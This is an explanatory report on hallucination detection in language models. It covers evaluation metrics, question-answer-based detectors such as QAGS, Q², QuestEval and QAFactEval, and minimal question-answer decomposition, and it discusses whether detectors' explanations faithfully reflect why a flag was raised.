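# Question-and-Answer Records and Self-Explanations in Hallucination Detection

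## What a hallucination flag is and what its explanation can claim

A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes writes fluent sentences that are false or that go beyond the document the model was given. Researchers call such content hallucination. People cannot check everything these models write, so developers build hallucination detectors, which read generated text and decide whether any of it is hallucinated. The detector may be a small classifier, a second language model, or the model that wrote the text. A flag is the detector's verdict that a text, a sentence or a single claim is hallucinated.

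Some detectors output only the flag and a number. Others also leave a trace, meaning any natural-language text about their work. A trace may be reasoning, a written rationale, or a question-answer record (the detector's questions about the text and the answers it compared or checked). The question "Why did it flag this sentence?" can mean either what is wrong with the sentence or what happened in the detector. A trace that answers one of these well may be useless for the other, though people tend to read it as the reason for the flag.

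### Two senses of "hallucination"

"Hallucination" has two main senses. It can mean content that is false about the world, or content that the source does not support. A source supports a claim if the claim follows from it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the field, includes both senses in its definition, which is convenient for a general term. But a given experiment usually measures only one, and a flag is hard to interpret without knowing which.

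*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is a hallucination in one sense but not in another. A document puts the 2024 Summer Olympics in the wrong place, a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". The answer is true but contradicts the document. If the model had repeated the document's error, its answer would have been false but fully supported by the document.

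Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. They counted any span of words that the article did not support as a hallucination, whether it contradicted the article (an intrinsic hallucination) or added something from outside it (an extrinsic one). By that standard, 76.9% of the summaries written by BBC journalists contained a hallucination. Presumably few of these were errors, because the journalists knew things that the body of the article left out. The summarization models of the time added outside material at similar rates, but over 90% of what they added was wrong. Lack of support in the article was therefore much stronger evidence that a statement was false when one of these models had written it than when a journalist had.

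Researchers also disagree about claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation should specify its reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the text a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues would also count many of the unknown claims as hallucinations. Two detectors can therefore label the same added detail differently even when both are working as intended.

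*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) would restrict the term "hallucination" to errors that a model states with confidence. A wrong answer that begins "I am not sure, but" would not count. The paper's audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error, so the broader usage is still more common.

### From text to flag

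Most detectors take in text, sometimes with evidence, which is either the source document or passages from a search. Detection that uses only the text and models, without this evidence, is called closed-book detection. The detector then computes a score, a single number that is higher when a hallucination seems more likely. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 detection methods, requires every method it compares to produce such a score. Finally, a threshold determines which scores lead to a flag. With a threshold of 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.51 gets a flag and one that scores 0.49 does not.

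Developers often choose the threshold by trying several values on a set of examples with known labels. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. Changing the threshold can make a flag appear or disappear even if the text and the model stay the same.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose 100 sentences include 20 hallucinated ones, and a detector flags 25 sentences, 15 of them correctly.

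- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 25, or 60%. A reviewer who works through the flags will find that four in ten are false alarms.
- **Recall** is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- **Balanced accuracy** averages the detector's accuracy on the hallucinated items with its accuracy on the sound ones. Here the detector gets 75% of the former right and 70 of 80, or 87.5%, of the latter, which averages to about 81%. The averaging matters because a detector that never flags anything would be right on 80 of the 100 sentences, while its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.
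- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. If two hallucinated sentences score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hallucinated sentence wins five of the six possible pairings, for an AUROC of 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

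Each of these can mislead on its own. Precision depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. One detector had an AUROC of 0.37 on one model's answers, clearly worse than guessing. It still scored a respectable-looking 0.73 on a measure that averages precision across thresholds, but 76.5% of the answers were hallucinated, so random flags would have scored slightly higher.

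Balanced accuracy does not show which kind of error a detector makes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models that return a verdict and a probability without an explanation. They used 2,675 responses that annotators had compared with their source material. Three of the models had almost the same balanced accuracy. The last column below is calculated from the study's error rates and its numbers of hallucinated (943) and sound (1,732) responses, and does not appear in the study itself.

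| Model | Hallucinations missed | Sound responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | about 92% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | about 75% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | about 64% |

A reviewer can mostly trust pplx's flags but should worry about the hallucinations it misses. With gpt-6-sol, false alarms are a bigger concern than missed hallucinations, since they make up more than a third of its flags.

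As for AUROC, a good ranking is of little use if the threshold sits in the wrong place. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, took systems that check whether a source supports a text, and set each system's threshold on some datasets before testing it on another. On one set of summaries, a checker called FactCC had an AUROC of 0.76 and, with its borrowed threshold, an accuracy of 18.4%. This is an extreme case, but the ordering at the top changed as well: the system with the best average AUROC was not the one with the best average accuracy. (In Opitz's paper the "positive" items are the supported texts, so a "false positive" there is a missed hallucination. Readers who move between papers have to watch for this.)

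### Three questions about a flag

These measures describe a detector over many items. A reviewer has one flag in front of her, and she can ask three things about it:

1. **Error:** is the flagged content wrong?
2. **Evidence:** what shows that it is wrong, or that it is sound?
3. **Cause:** what made the detector flag it?

A reviewer can answer the questions of error and evidence by checking the source or facts about the world, without examining the detector. The reviewer could do this even if the flag had been assigned at random. The question of cause is about the detector alone, and it has an answer even when the flag is a false alarm.

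An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. The minutes of a town council record the approval of a bridge repair costing £2.1 million. A language model summarizes the minutes, and one long sentence of the summary gives the cost as £3.1 million. A crude detector flags any sentence with more than 30 words, and it flags this one because it has 41. A second language model then receives the flag, the sentence and the minutes, and is told to explain the flag. It writes, "Flagged because the summary gives the cost as £3.1 million, while the minutes give £2.1 million."

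The explanation describes the error correctly and points to the right evidence, and a reviewer can confirm it in seconds. But it is wrong about what caused the flag, which was the sentence's length. The flag stays if someone corrects the figure and keeps the 41 words, but disappears if someone keeps the wrong figure and cuts the sentence to 12 words. Believing the explanation does no harm when the reviewer is only fixing the summary. But if she also concludes that the detector compares figures with the minutes, she will trust the short sentences it passed and miss any wrong figures in them.

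*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares established hallucination detectors with simple statistics of answer length on question-answering data, and finds that the length statistics rival or beat some sophisticated methods. A score can evidently separate good answers from bad ones fairly well without comparing them with the facts. Kim and colleagues report that the detection methods they re-evaluated flagged answers that openly express uncertainty more often than confident errors. When length or hedging drives the score, a fluent explanation about a factual mistake misdescribes why the answer was flagged.

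### Traces that produce the flag and explanations that follow it

How much a trace can reveal about a flag's cause depends first on when the trace is produced. A flag-producing trace comes before the verdict, and the detector computes the flag from it, so changing the trace can change the flag. Suppose a program runs the question "What did the repair cost?" on two texts, gets "£3.1 million" from the summary and "£2.1 million" from the minutes, and raises a flag because the answers differ. Changing one answer to match the other would remove the flag. A model writes a post-hoc explanation after the detector has reached its verdict, so the explanation cannot have caused the flag, however well it fits.

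A post-hoc explanation can still be true. Someone who knew how the word counter worked could write afterwards, "Flagged because the sentence has 41 words", and be right about the cause, though the note would not help anyone find the error. When a language model writes a paragraph of reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning could have shaped the verdict, but the model might have given the same verdict whatever the paragraph said. The program that compares answers is built to base its flag on them, so its record shows why the flag followed from the answers, but it does not show why the model that read the minutes answered as it did.

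A self-explanation is a model's own natural-language account of why it gave an output or verdict. A different model wrote the explanation in the council case, so it was not a self-explanation. The wording of a self-explanation cannot establish that the model has better access to the cause of its verdict than an outsider would, so that claim needs separate evidence.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary for this. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example of plausibility without any assurance of faithfulness, which is close to the council case, a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations and then produces explanations of another model's decisions.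 The generator learns what people find a good reason, but nothing in its training ties its explanations to how the other model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. A reader who finds an explanation sensible has measured its plausibility, and if she already knew how the model worked, she would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what mattered to the model. Establishing faithfulness takes tests on the detector itself, such as removing the stated reason and checking whether the flag remains. Jacovi and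 Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is.

They are equally suspicious of the claim that a method is interpretable by design, and think it should be verified. So a detector's developers cannot establish that its explanations of flags are faithful just by describing the system as transparent.

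Much of the literature, including Maynez and colleagues, calls a summary "faithful" when its source supports it, and Alansari and Luqman accordingly speak of "faithfulness hallucinations". "The explanation is faithful" could therefore mean either that the explanation agrees with the document or that it correctly describes the detector. The rest of this report uses "supported" or "unsupported" for texts and claims, and reserves "faithful" for explanations that correctly describe the detector.

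A detector that outputs only a score makes no false claim about what caused the score, but it gives a reviewer little to dispute. From a score of 0.93, she can't tell which words are wrong (researchers call finding them localization) or which passage to look up, so she has to redo the whole check herself. She also can't simply trust high scores. In tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues, gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. With a question-answer record, she can object that the question was badly worded or that the minutes give a different answer. Correcting the answer can remove the flag if the flag depends on that answer, but refuting a rationale written after the fact won't change the score.

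## Comparing answers from the text with answers from its source

The program that looked up the cost of the bridge repair in both a summary and a set of minutes is a simplified version of a family of detectors. Researchers built the first ones to check machine-written summaries of news articles. If an article supports a summary, a question about the content should get the same answer from both texts. Differing answers therefore point to a hallucination, which for all these detectors means content that the source does not support.

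*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives an example of why matching words is not enough. An article reports that the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, has died a few weeks after her 117th birthday. A model's summary says she died "on March 5, 1898". The date appears in the article, and the mistake shows only when someone asks when she died. FEQA answers such questions from the article and compares the answers with the summary's wording. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) presents a very similar method, QAGS, which answers each question from both texts.

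### How QAGS computes a score

QAGS works through a summary in five steps:

1. A language-processing tool marks names and noun phrases in the summary, and QAGS takes ten of them as answers to ask about.
2. A question-writing model reads the summary with each phrase in turn and writes ten questions that the phrase should answer, which makes 100 in all.
3. QAGS drops duplicates, very short questions and questions for which the answering model finds no answer. It keeps the 20 that the question writer rates most probable.
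4. The answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. It can only copy a stretch of text or return "unanswerable".
5. QAGS scores how well the two answers match and averages the results over all the questions.

The match score is token-level F1, where tokens are roughly words. If *a* is the share of the first answer's words that also occur in the second, and *b* is the share of the second answer's words that also occur in the first, the score is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). Identical answers score 1 and answers with no words in common score 0. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the article dates an attack to "Friday" and the summary dates it to "Friday afternoon". All of the first answer's words and half of the second's occur in the other answer, so the score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

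Counting shared words is a crude way to compare answers. In the same example, the attacker is Usman Khan in the article and Faisal Khan in the summary, and the wrong name still scores 0.5 because the surname matches. In another, "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" are both correct answers to where some mummified birds were found, but they score 0 because they share no words.

Wang and colleagues write the quantity that QAGS approximates as

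$$E_{Q \sim p(Q|Y)}\left[D\big(p(A|Q,X),\; p(A|Q,Y)\big)\right]$$

Here *X* is the source, *Y* the summary, *Q* a question and *A* an answer. *p*(*Q*|*Y*) is the probability that the question writer produces a given question from the summary. *p*(*A*|*Q*,*X*) and *p*(*A*|*Q*,*Y*) are the probabilities that the answering model gives to each possible answer when it reads the source and when it reads the summary. *D* measures how similar these two sets are, and *E* is the average over all possible questions, weighted by their probability. Nobody can list all possible questions, so QAGS takes an unweighted average over its 20 questions, and it compares only the most probable answer from each text.

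A high score therefore suggests that the source supports the summary, so the detector flags summaries that score below the threshold. The detectors in the previous section score in the opposite direction.

### Reading a record row by row

Wang and colleagues illustrate QAGS with a rugby report. In the report, Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, Ryan Hall went to the sin-bin for the first time in his career, and Leeds extended their unbeaten run against Castleford to six matches. The summary gives the try to Kevin Sinfield and has Hall "sent to Leeds Rhino" for the first time. Three questions produce this record:

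| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the report | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | (unanswerable) | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

The score is (0 + 0 + 1) / 3, or one third.

The first row is very useful because it shows a reviewer that the summary names the wrong scorer and which name to look for in the report, so she can check the error in seconds.

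The second row is misleading because the mistake is in the question. Ryan Hall is the right man, but the report does not support the claim that anyone sent him to Leeds Rhino. The question writer copied that claim from the summary, so the answering model was right to find no answer. A reviewer who checks only the answer column will find Hall in the report and may dismiss the row as a false alarm.

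In the matching row, the question refers to wins, but the report says that Leeds were unbeaten in six matches, which could include a draw. Both texts still give the answer "six matches", so a match confirms the number but not the rest of the question.

The record does, however, show what caused the flag. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If someone corrects "Kevin Sinfield" to "Joel Moon", the first match becomes 1, the score rises to two thirds and the flag disappears, although the mistake about Hall is still there.

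### How well the scores matched human judgments

Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and on 239 summaries from XSUM, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Three crowd workers judged whether the article supported each sentence. The human score for a summary was the share of its sentences that most of the workers judged supported. The researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the human scores and the QAGS scores. On their scale, the correlation is 100 when the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

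On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS reached 54.5, against 29.7 for the best older metric. The gain was large, but the older metrics were weak baselines. Most of them count the words a summary shares with one written by a person, and were never meant to catch a wrong name in an otherwise similar sentence. On XSUM the lead was much smaller, with 17.5 for QAGS and 13.2 for the best older metric.

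XSUM summaries rephrase their articles much more heavily, so people also find it harder to judge whether the article supports them. Crowd workers agreed less on them (0.34, against 0.51 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement). A hand check of 400 XSUM rows points to a further cause. The answering model gave a wrong answer from the summary in only 1.75% of them, but from the article in 32.5%. In another 8%, both answers were right but F1 did not count them as equivalent. The 32.5% is probably the most important number in the paper for a reviewer, because it shows how often the "answer from the source", which is a model's reading of the source, can be wrong.

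Asking more questions raised the correlation. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, it was about 41 with five or ten questions, 54.5 with 20 and 57.9 with 50. On XSUM it rose only from 15.6 to 17.7. Using a better answering model did not help. Of the three models tried, the one that scored highest on a standard reading test gave the lowest correlation on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

Later results only partly support the original figures. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) re-ran QAGS on the same CNN and Daily Mail summaries in *MQAG*, and it scored 43.7. BERTScore, an older similarity metric, scored 58.4, up from 27.6 in the first study, when it used a newer language model and compared each summary with the article itself.

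### What the later metrics changed

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) changed how the answers are compared. The metric checks a chatbot's reply against a passage it should be based on. For the question "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed?", the answers "LA" and "Los Angeles" share no word, so F1 would give them 0. Q² attaches each answer to the question and passes the pair to an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the reply's answer follows from the passage's answer, the row gets 1. If the answers contradict each other or one is missing, it gets 0. In the remaining cases, it gets the F1 score. With a threshold of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of the replies correctly, compared with 73.1% when it compared answers using only F1. If no question passes the filter, Q² runs the entailment model on the whole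 reply instead, so any resulting flag has no question-answer record.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) uses questions from the summary to produce a precision score, much as in QAGS. It adds questions from the source to produce a recall score, which depends on whether the summary contains the answers and gives more weight to important questions. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, as in F1. A summary with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 therefore gets 0.45, the same as a summary with 0.45 on both. The first is mostly supported but leaves a lot out, while the second has a serious problem with support. So a low QuestEval score may reflect omissions rather than hallucination. In tests by Scialom and colleagues, the precision questions alone agreed better with human ratings of consistency (46.5) than the full metric did (42.0).

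MQAG turns the questions into multiple choice. One model writes a question and its answer from the summary, another adds three wrong options, and an answering model gives a probability to each of the four, once from the summary and once from the source. MQAG then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, by adding up the differences and halving the sum. If the summary gives 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the source gives 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0, the distance is (0.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.7, and the row scores 0.3. This avoids comparing strings of words, and on XSUM the correlation was 40.7, against 20.0 for QAGS in the same study. The record is less informative, though. The options all come from models that read the summary, so nothing guarantees that the source's real answer is among them. (SelfCheckGPT, a detector for text without a source, uses a version of MQAG as well.)

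*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) kept the basic design and varied one component at a time. Changing the answering model changed balanced accuracy by less than two points. The choice of phrases to ask about mattered far more. Asking only about names lowered balanced accuracy by 11 points, since summaries contained only three names on average. The question-generating model mattered too. The best one produced long, clumsy questions that copied most of the summary sentence, typically about 17 tokens against about 10 for the others. The extra detail helped the answering model find the right place in the article. With the best components, QAFactEval reached a balanced accuracy of 77.8% on a benchmark of six datasets, against 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best metric that used entailment alone.

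*TRUE* (2022) compares methods more broadly, on summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking. Averaged over nine datasets, Q² had an AUROC of 80.7%. Two methods that run entailment models directly on the texts had 81.5% and 81.4%, and QuestEval had 71.4%. The gap between Q² and QuestEval is weak evidence about their designs, because the researchers rebuilt Q² around a much larger model (11 billion parameters) and ran QuestEval as released. Averaging Q²'s scores with those of the two entailment methods raised the AUROC to 86.0%, so the approaches must make partly different mistakes.

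Averaging can hide an error, as an example in *TRUE* shows. French police had questioned a presidential candidate and his wife over claims that she had been paid for fake work, and a summary turned this into claims that she had "worked illegally". Most of the questions from Q² got the same answer from both texts, so the matching rows outweighed the bad one in the average. *TRUE* suggests scoring a text by its worst row instead, though this causes more false alarms.

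### Finding the error within a summary

All these tests measure whether a metric can distinguish good texts from bad ones. But a question-answer record is appealing largely because it should also point to the error. Wang and colleagues say that the questions and answers indicate which words are inconsistent and why. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, likewise describes these methods as more interpretable than entailment checking because they work on single names and phrases.

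Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested this in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*. They took model-written summaries in which annotators had marked every unsupported word, and counted a name or noun phrase as unsupported if it contained at least one such word. They then used each metric's match score for a phrase to decide whether to flag it, and compared the flags with the annotators' marks. This setup favored the metrics because it left out errors in verbs and other words that the metrics don't generate questions about, which made up about a quarter of the unsupported words.

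They tested QuestEval (with the summary questions only) and QAFactEval against exact match and DAE. Exact match flags a phrase if it contains a noun, name, number, adjective or pronoun that does not occur in the article. DAE is a trained model that checks each grammatical link between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject.

QuestEval and QAFactEval were competitive at judging whole summaries, and they clearly beat both alternatives on one of the three test sets. They were worse than exact match at locating errors on all three. The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the precision and recall of the flags on phrases. It covers only phrases for which both question-based metrics had kept a question, so skipped phrases do not lower their scores.

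| Method | XSUM summaries (GD21 dataset) | CNN/Daily Mail summaries (CLIFF dataset) | XSUM summaries (CLIFF dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

DAE had an advantage because it was trained on human labels for other XSUM summaries. Exact match uses no training, and it cannot catch even the wrong date of death in the FEQA example. QuestEval scores barely higher than a method that flags every phrase, which would score about 0.18, 0.04 and 0.44 by a rough calculation from the share of unsupported phrases in the full test sets.

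### How questions inherit errors

Kamoi and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what happened in the second rugby row. In their example, a summary says that someone has been collecting matchbox labels for the past 15 years. The article supports the matchbox labels but not the 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the question writer produces "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" This question repeats the error from another part of the summary's sentence, so the right response is "unanswerable", and the metric wrongly flags the matchbox labels.

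In XSUM summaries that contained an error, nearly all of QAFactEval's questions and about half of QuestEval's copied at least one unsupported word. For CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the shares were about 45% and 26%, respectively. QAFactEval copies unsupported words more often because its questions are longer, but their length also made it good at judging whole summaries.

The two findings are compatible because a question can only inherit an error from a summary that contains one. The wrongly flagged phrase therefore lowers the score of a summary that should score low anyway. The flag on the summary is right, and the record correctly shows which rows produced it, but those rows can still point the reviewer to the wrong words.

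Inherited errors explain only some of QAFactEval's mistakes. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, it cleared 93% of supported phrases when the question was clean, but only 65% when the question contained material from outside the article. On one XSUM set, the two figures were almost the same (65% and 64%). On the other, QAFactEval cleared only 29% of supported phrases even with clean questions. Those failures had another cause, perhaps misreadings of the article like those Wang and colleagues found.

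### Would stronger models solve the problem?

Kamoi and colleagues argue that better models would not solve this problem. Even a perfect answering model would not help, because "unanswerable" is the correct response to a question with a false premise. A better question writer cannot reliably leave out the doubtful details, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are, and a very short question may fit several answers. Suppose a summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, and the article also reports it in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" seems clear from the summary alone, but if the answering model returns only Norfolk and Lincolnshire, Cambridgeshire looks wrong.

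To test this, the researchers wrote the questions themselves instead of generating them automatically. They wrote 2,186 questions about phrases in 150 summaries, in short, medium and long versions. For a summary about plans for a new hospital, the short version was "What does the plan propose to build?" and the long one added that the plan had received a £3m boost from the government. QAFactEval's models still answered the questions and compared the answers. No version located errors better than the automatic questions did. When the researchers used the annotators' marks to pick the best version for each phrase afterwards, the results improved significantly. Many phrases therefore had a good question, but choosing it required already knowing where the errors were.

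I find this convincing as a criticism of the design, and less so as a prediction about models.

The argument depends on these metrics allowing the answering model to return only an answer or "unanswerable", and on their attaching the result to the answer phrase alone. A model that could reply that the article mentions matchbox labels but not 15 years would have found the error. The human study also did not change the answering step, so it did not test what a much better reader could do with the same questions.

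In a later study, Manakul and colleagues replaced MQAG's small, specially trained question writer with GPT-3, a far larger general model. The correlation with human judgments fell from 50.8 to 39.2 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and from 39.6 to 13.0 on XSUM, which counts against the idea that a bigger model automatically writes better questions. But GPT-3 is very old by 2026 standards and was not trained for this task, and the study scored whole summaries and did not measure localization, so the claim of Kamoi and colleagues remains largely untested for current models. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which describes a summarization system for languages with few resources, still presents the older metrics QAGS and QuestEval as evaluation frameworks.

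Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment methods. They point out that a long question and its answer together contain nearly everything in the original sentence, so checking the pair against the article is a weak form of entailment checking with an extra step that can go wrong.

A reviewer with such a record can partly make up for the weakness by reading "unanswerable" as a doubt about the question and answer together. In the rugby case, this leads her from Ryan Hall to the words "sent to Leeds Rhino". She also has to allow for the answering model simply failing. Fabbri and colleagues give an example in which an article says that the band Twisted Sister will perform two shows, but the model still finds "Who will perform two shows?" unanswerable. Another response is to change the questions by splitting each sentence into minimal question-answer pairs, which leave less room for an error to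 spread.

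## Splitting a sentence into minimal question-answer pairs

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) introduces QASemConsistency, a method that breaks a sentence into very small question-answer pairs, such as "How did someone die? From measles". A person or a model then checks every pair against a reference text, which may be the article that a summary is based on, a person's Wikipedia page, or a web page that an AI search engine cites. As in the previous section, a hallucination is content that the reference does not support.

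QAGS has to find an answer in the article. Here each pair already contains the answer from the sentence, so the checker only decides whether the reference supports the pair. A pair counts as unsupported if the reference contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

### Predicates and arguments

A predicate is a word that describes an event or a state, usually a verb. Its arguments are the phrases that say who took part, what the event involved, and when, where or how it happened. The sentence "Mary bought a book yesterday and gave it to John with a smile" has two predicates and seven pairs:

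| Predicate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| bought | Who bought something? | Mary |
| bought | What did someone buy? | A book |
| bought | When did someone buy something? | Yesterday |
| gave | Who gave something? | Mary |
| gave | Who did someone give something to? | John |
| gave | What did someone give? | A book |
| gave | How did someone give something? | With a smile |

Nouns can be predicates too, since "the death of a man" describes an event just as "a man died" does.

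The idea comes from a branch of formal semantics that treats events as things one can make statements about. In its notation, the first half of the sentence is

$$\exists e\,\big(\text{Buying}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e, \text{Mary}) \land \text{Theme}(e, \text{book}) \land \text{Time}(e, \text{yesterday})\big)$$

This means that there was an event *e*, that it was a buying, that Mary did it, that she bought a book, and that it happened yesterday. Each pair corresponds roughly to one of the statements about *e* after the first.

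The questions follow a fixed template. *QASem Parsing* (2022) describes its seven slots, which are for a question word, an auxiliary, the verb, a preposition and three placeholders. The placeholders hold words like "someone" and "something", so the question leaves out the other details of the sentence. This helps with the inherited errors that Kamoi and colleagues found. Their example "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" would become "What has someone been collecting?", and the 15 years would go in a separate pair. Doubt about the 15 years could then no longer cause the matchbox labels to be flagged.

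In QASemConsistency, the parser that writes the pairs is a language model with 3 billion parameters. It reads the sentence together with one predicate at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, writes the pairs for sentences like "John is a musician", which the parser's training data did not cover.

### The measles summary

Cattan and colleagues' main example is an article about a 25-year-old man who died in Swansea during a measles epidemic. Tests confirmed that he had measles, but a post-mortem examination could not establish whether measles killed him. An inquest was due to open on Tuesday and then adjourn for further tests. A model wrote in its summary that a man "died of measles", that an inquest into his death "has been opened and adjourned", and that a post-mortem examination had earlier failed to establish how he got the illness.

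The summary wrongly gives measles as the cause of death, misreports what the examination failed to find out, and wrongly says that the inquest has already opened. Cattan and colleagues list 12 pairs for it, leaving out a few for brevity. The article supports seven of them, including those stating that a man died, that he got measles, and that a post-mortem examination failed to do something. The score is the share of supported pairs, 7/12 or about 58%.

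The researchers compare the pairs with the claims that FActScore produces. FActScore is a 2023 metric in which a language model rewrites a text as short statements called atomic claims. The score is the share of these claims that a reference supports. Following the FActScore instructions, GPT-4o wrote five claims for the summary. The article supports only one of them, that a post-mortem examination took place, so the score is 1/5. The table lists the unsupported pairs and claims for each mistake.

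| Mistake in the summary | Unsupported pairs | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of death | How did someone die? From measles | The man died of measles |
| What the examination failed to find out | Why was someone examined? To establish how he got the illness | The examination failed to establish how he got measles |
| | What did something fail to do? To establish how he got the illness | |
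| | What didn't something establish? How he got the illness | |
| Inquest not yet open | What has been opened? An inquest into the death of a man | An inquest has been opened |
| | | The inquest has been adjourned |

The first row shows the advantage of pairs most clearly. "The man died of measles" combines the death, which the article reports, with its cause, which it does not state. A reviewer who sees only that the claim is unsupported can't tell which part is the problem. Splitting the claim into pairs shows that the article supports "Who died? A man" but not "How did someone die? From measles."

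Still, 7/12 against 1/5 exaggerates the difference for someone who wants to correct the summary, because the claims also reveal all three mistakes and there are only five to read. Three of the five unsupported pairs describe the same mistake, so the score is not a count of errors. The inquest pair also needs careful reading, because the article does mention an inquest and the mistake is in the question's words "has been opened".

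Q² also scores 1/5 on this summary, but its record is much less helpful. It flags "a man" and "a post-mortem examination", although the article mentions both, because its questions repeat mistakes from the summary ("Who died of measles?"). The only phrase it accepts is "an inquest", so it misses the mistake about the opening.

### Can people label the pairs consistently?

Cattan and colleagues collected labels for 3,098 pairs. The pairs came from 74 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, a few dozen biographies by ChatGPT and other models, and 41 answers from AI search engines. Three trained crowd workers labeled each pair, and the majority vote set the final label.

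The workers first marked which answers the reference mentioned or implied. If a summary mentioned a woman and the article mentioned only a man, every pair with "a woman" as its answer automatically counted as unsupported. The workers then judged the remaining pairs, which the researchers advised them to turn into statements in their heads.

Agreement among the raters was high. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the summaries, 0.78 for the biographies and 0.67 for the search answers. The summaries came from CLIFF, a dataset whose original annotators had highlighted unsupported words with a kappa of only 0.35. Part of the gain probably comes from the setup, because people who highlight words also have to decide where an error starts and ends. Here the parser had already fixed the pairs, and an annotator had removed the nonsensical ones.

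For 27% of the predicates, the reference supported some question-answer pairs but not others, a difference that a single verdict on the whole event would have hidden. For the other 73%, all the pairs had the same label, so splitting the event did not change the verdict.

The new labels also revealed errors that the highlighting had missed. Ten of the 74 summaries had no highlighted words in CLIFF but at least one unsupported pair. When the researchers reread these ten, they judged that seven did contain unsupported content, two were open to interpretation, and the new annotators had been wrong about one. In one of the seven, the summary says that the United States suspended talks with Russia "to try to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, while the article says that the talks were meant to sustain one. The pair "Why has someone suspended something?" drew attention to this phrase, which is easy to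 skim past in the full sentence. The researchers were checking their own method, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

Cattan and colleagues also asked people which of two summaries of the same article was more consistent with it, and by how much. Across only 37 comparisons, the difference between the summaries' pair scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with these judgments, compared with 0.11 for scores based on the highlighted words and 0.20 for question-based scores. On 16 comparisons of biographies, the correlations were 0.71 for pair scores, 0.67 for FActScore and 0.81 for question-based scores, but the sample was too small to rank the three methods.

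### How well models check the pairs

To automate the check, Cattan and colleagues had each model judge whether the reference text supported a single question-answer pair. MiniCheck and TrueTeacher are trained to judge support, while GPT-4o and Gemma 2 are general language models that received instructions and examples. The table gives their balanced accuracy on the pairs.

| Model | Summaries | Biographies | Search answers |
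|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 82.4% | 79.2% |
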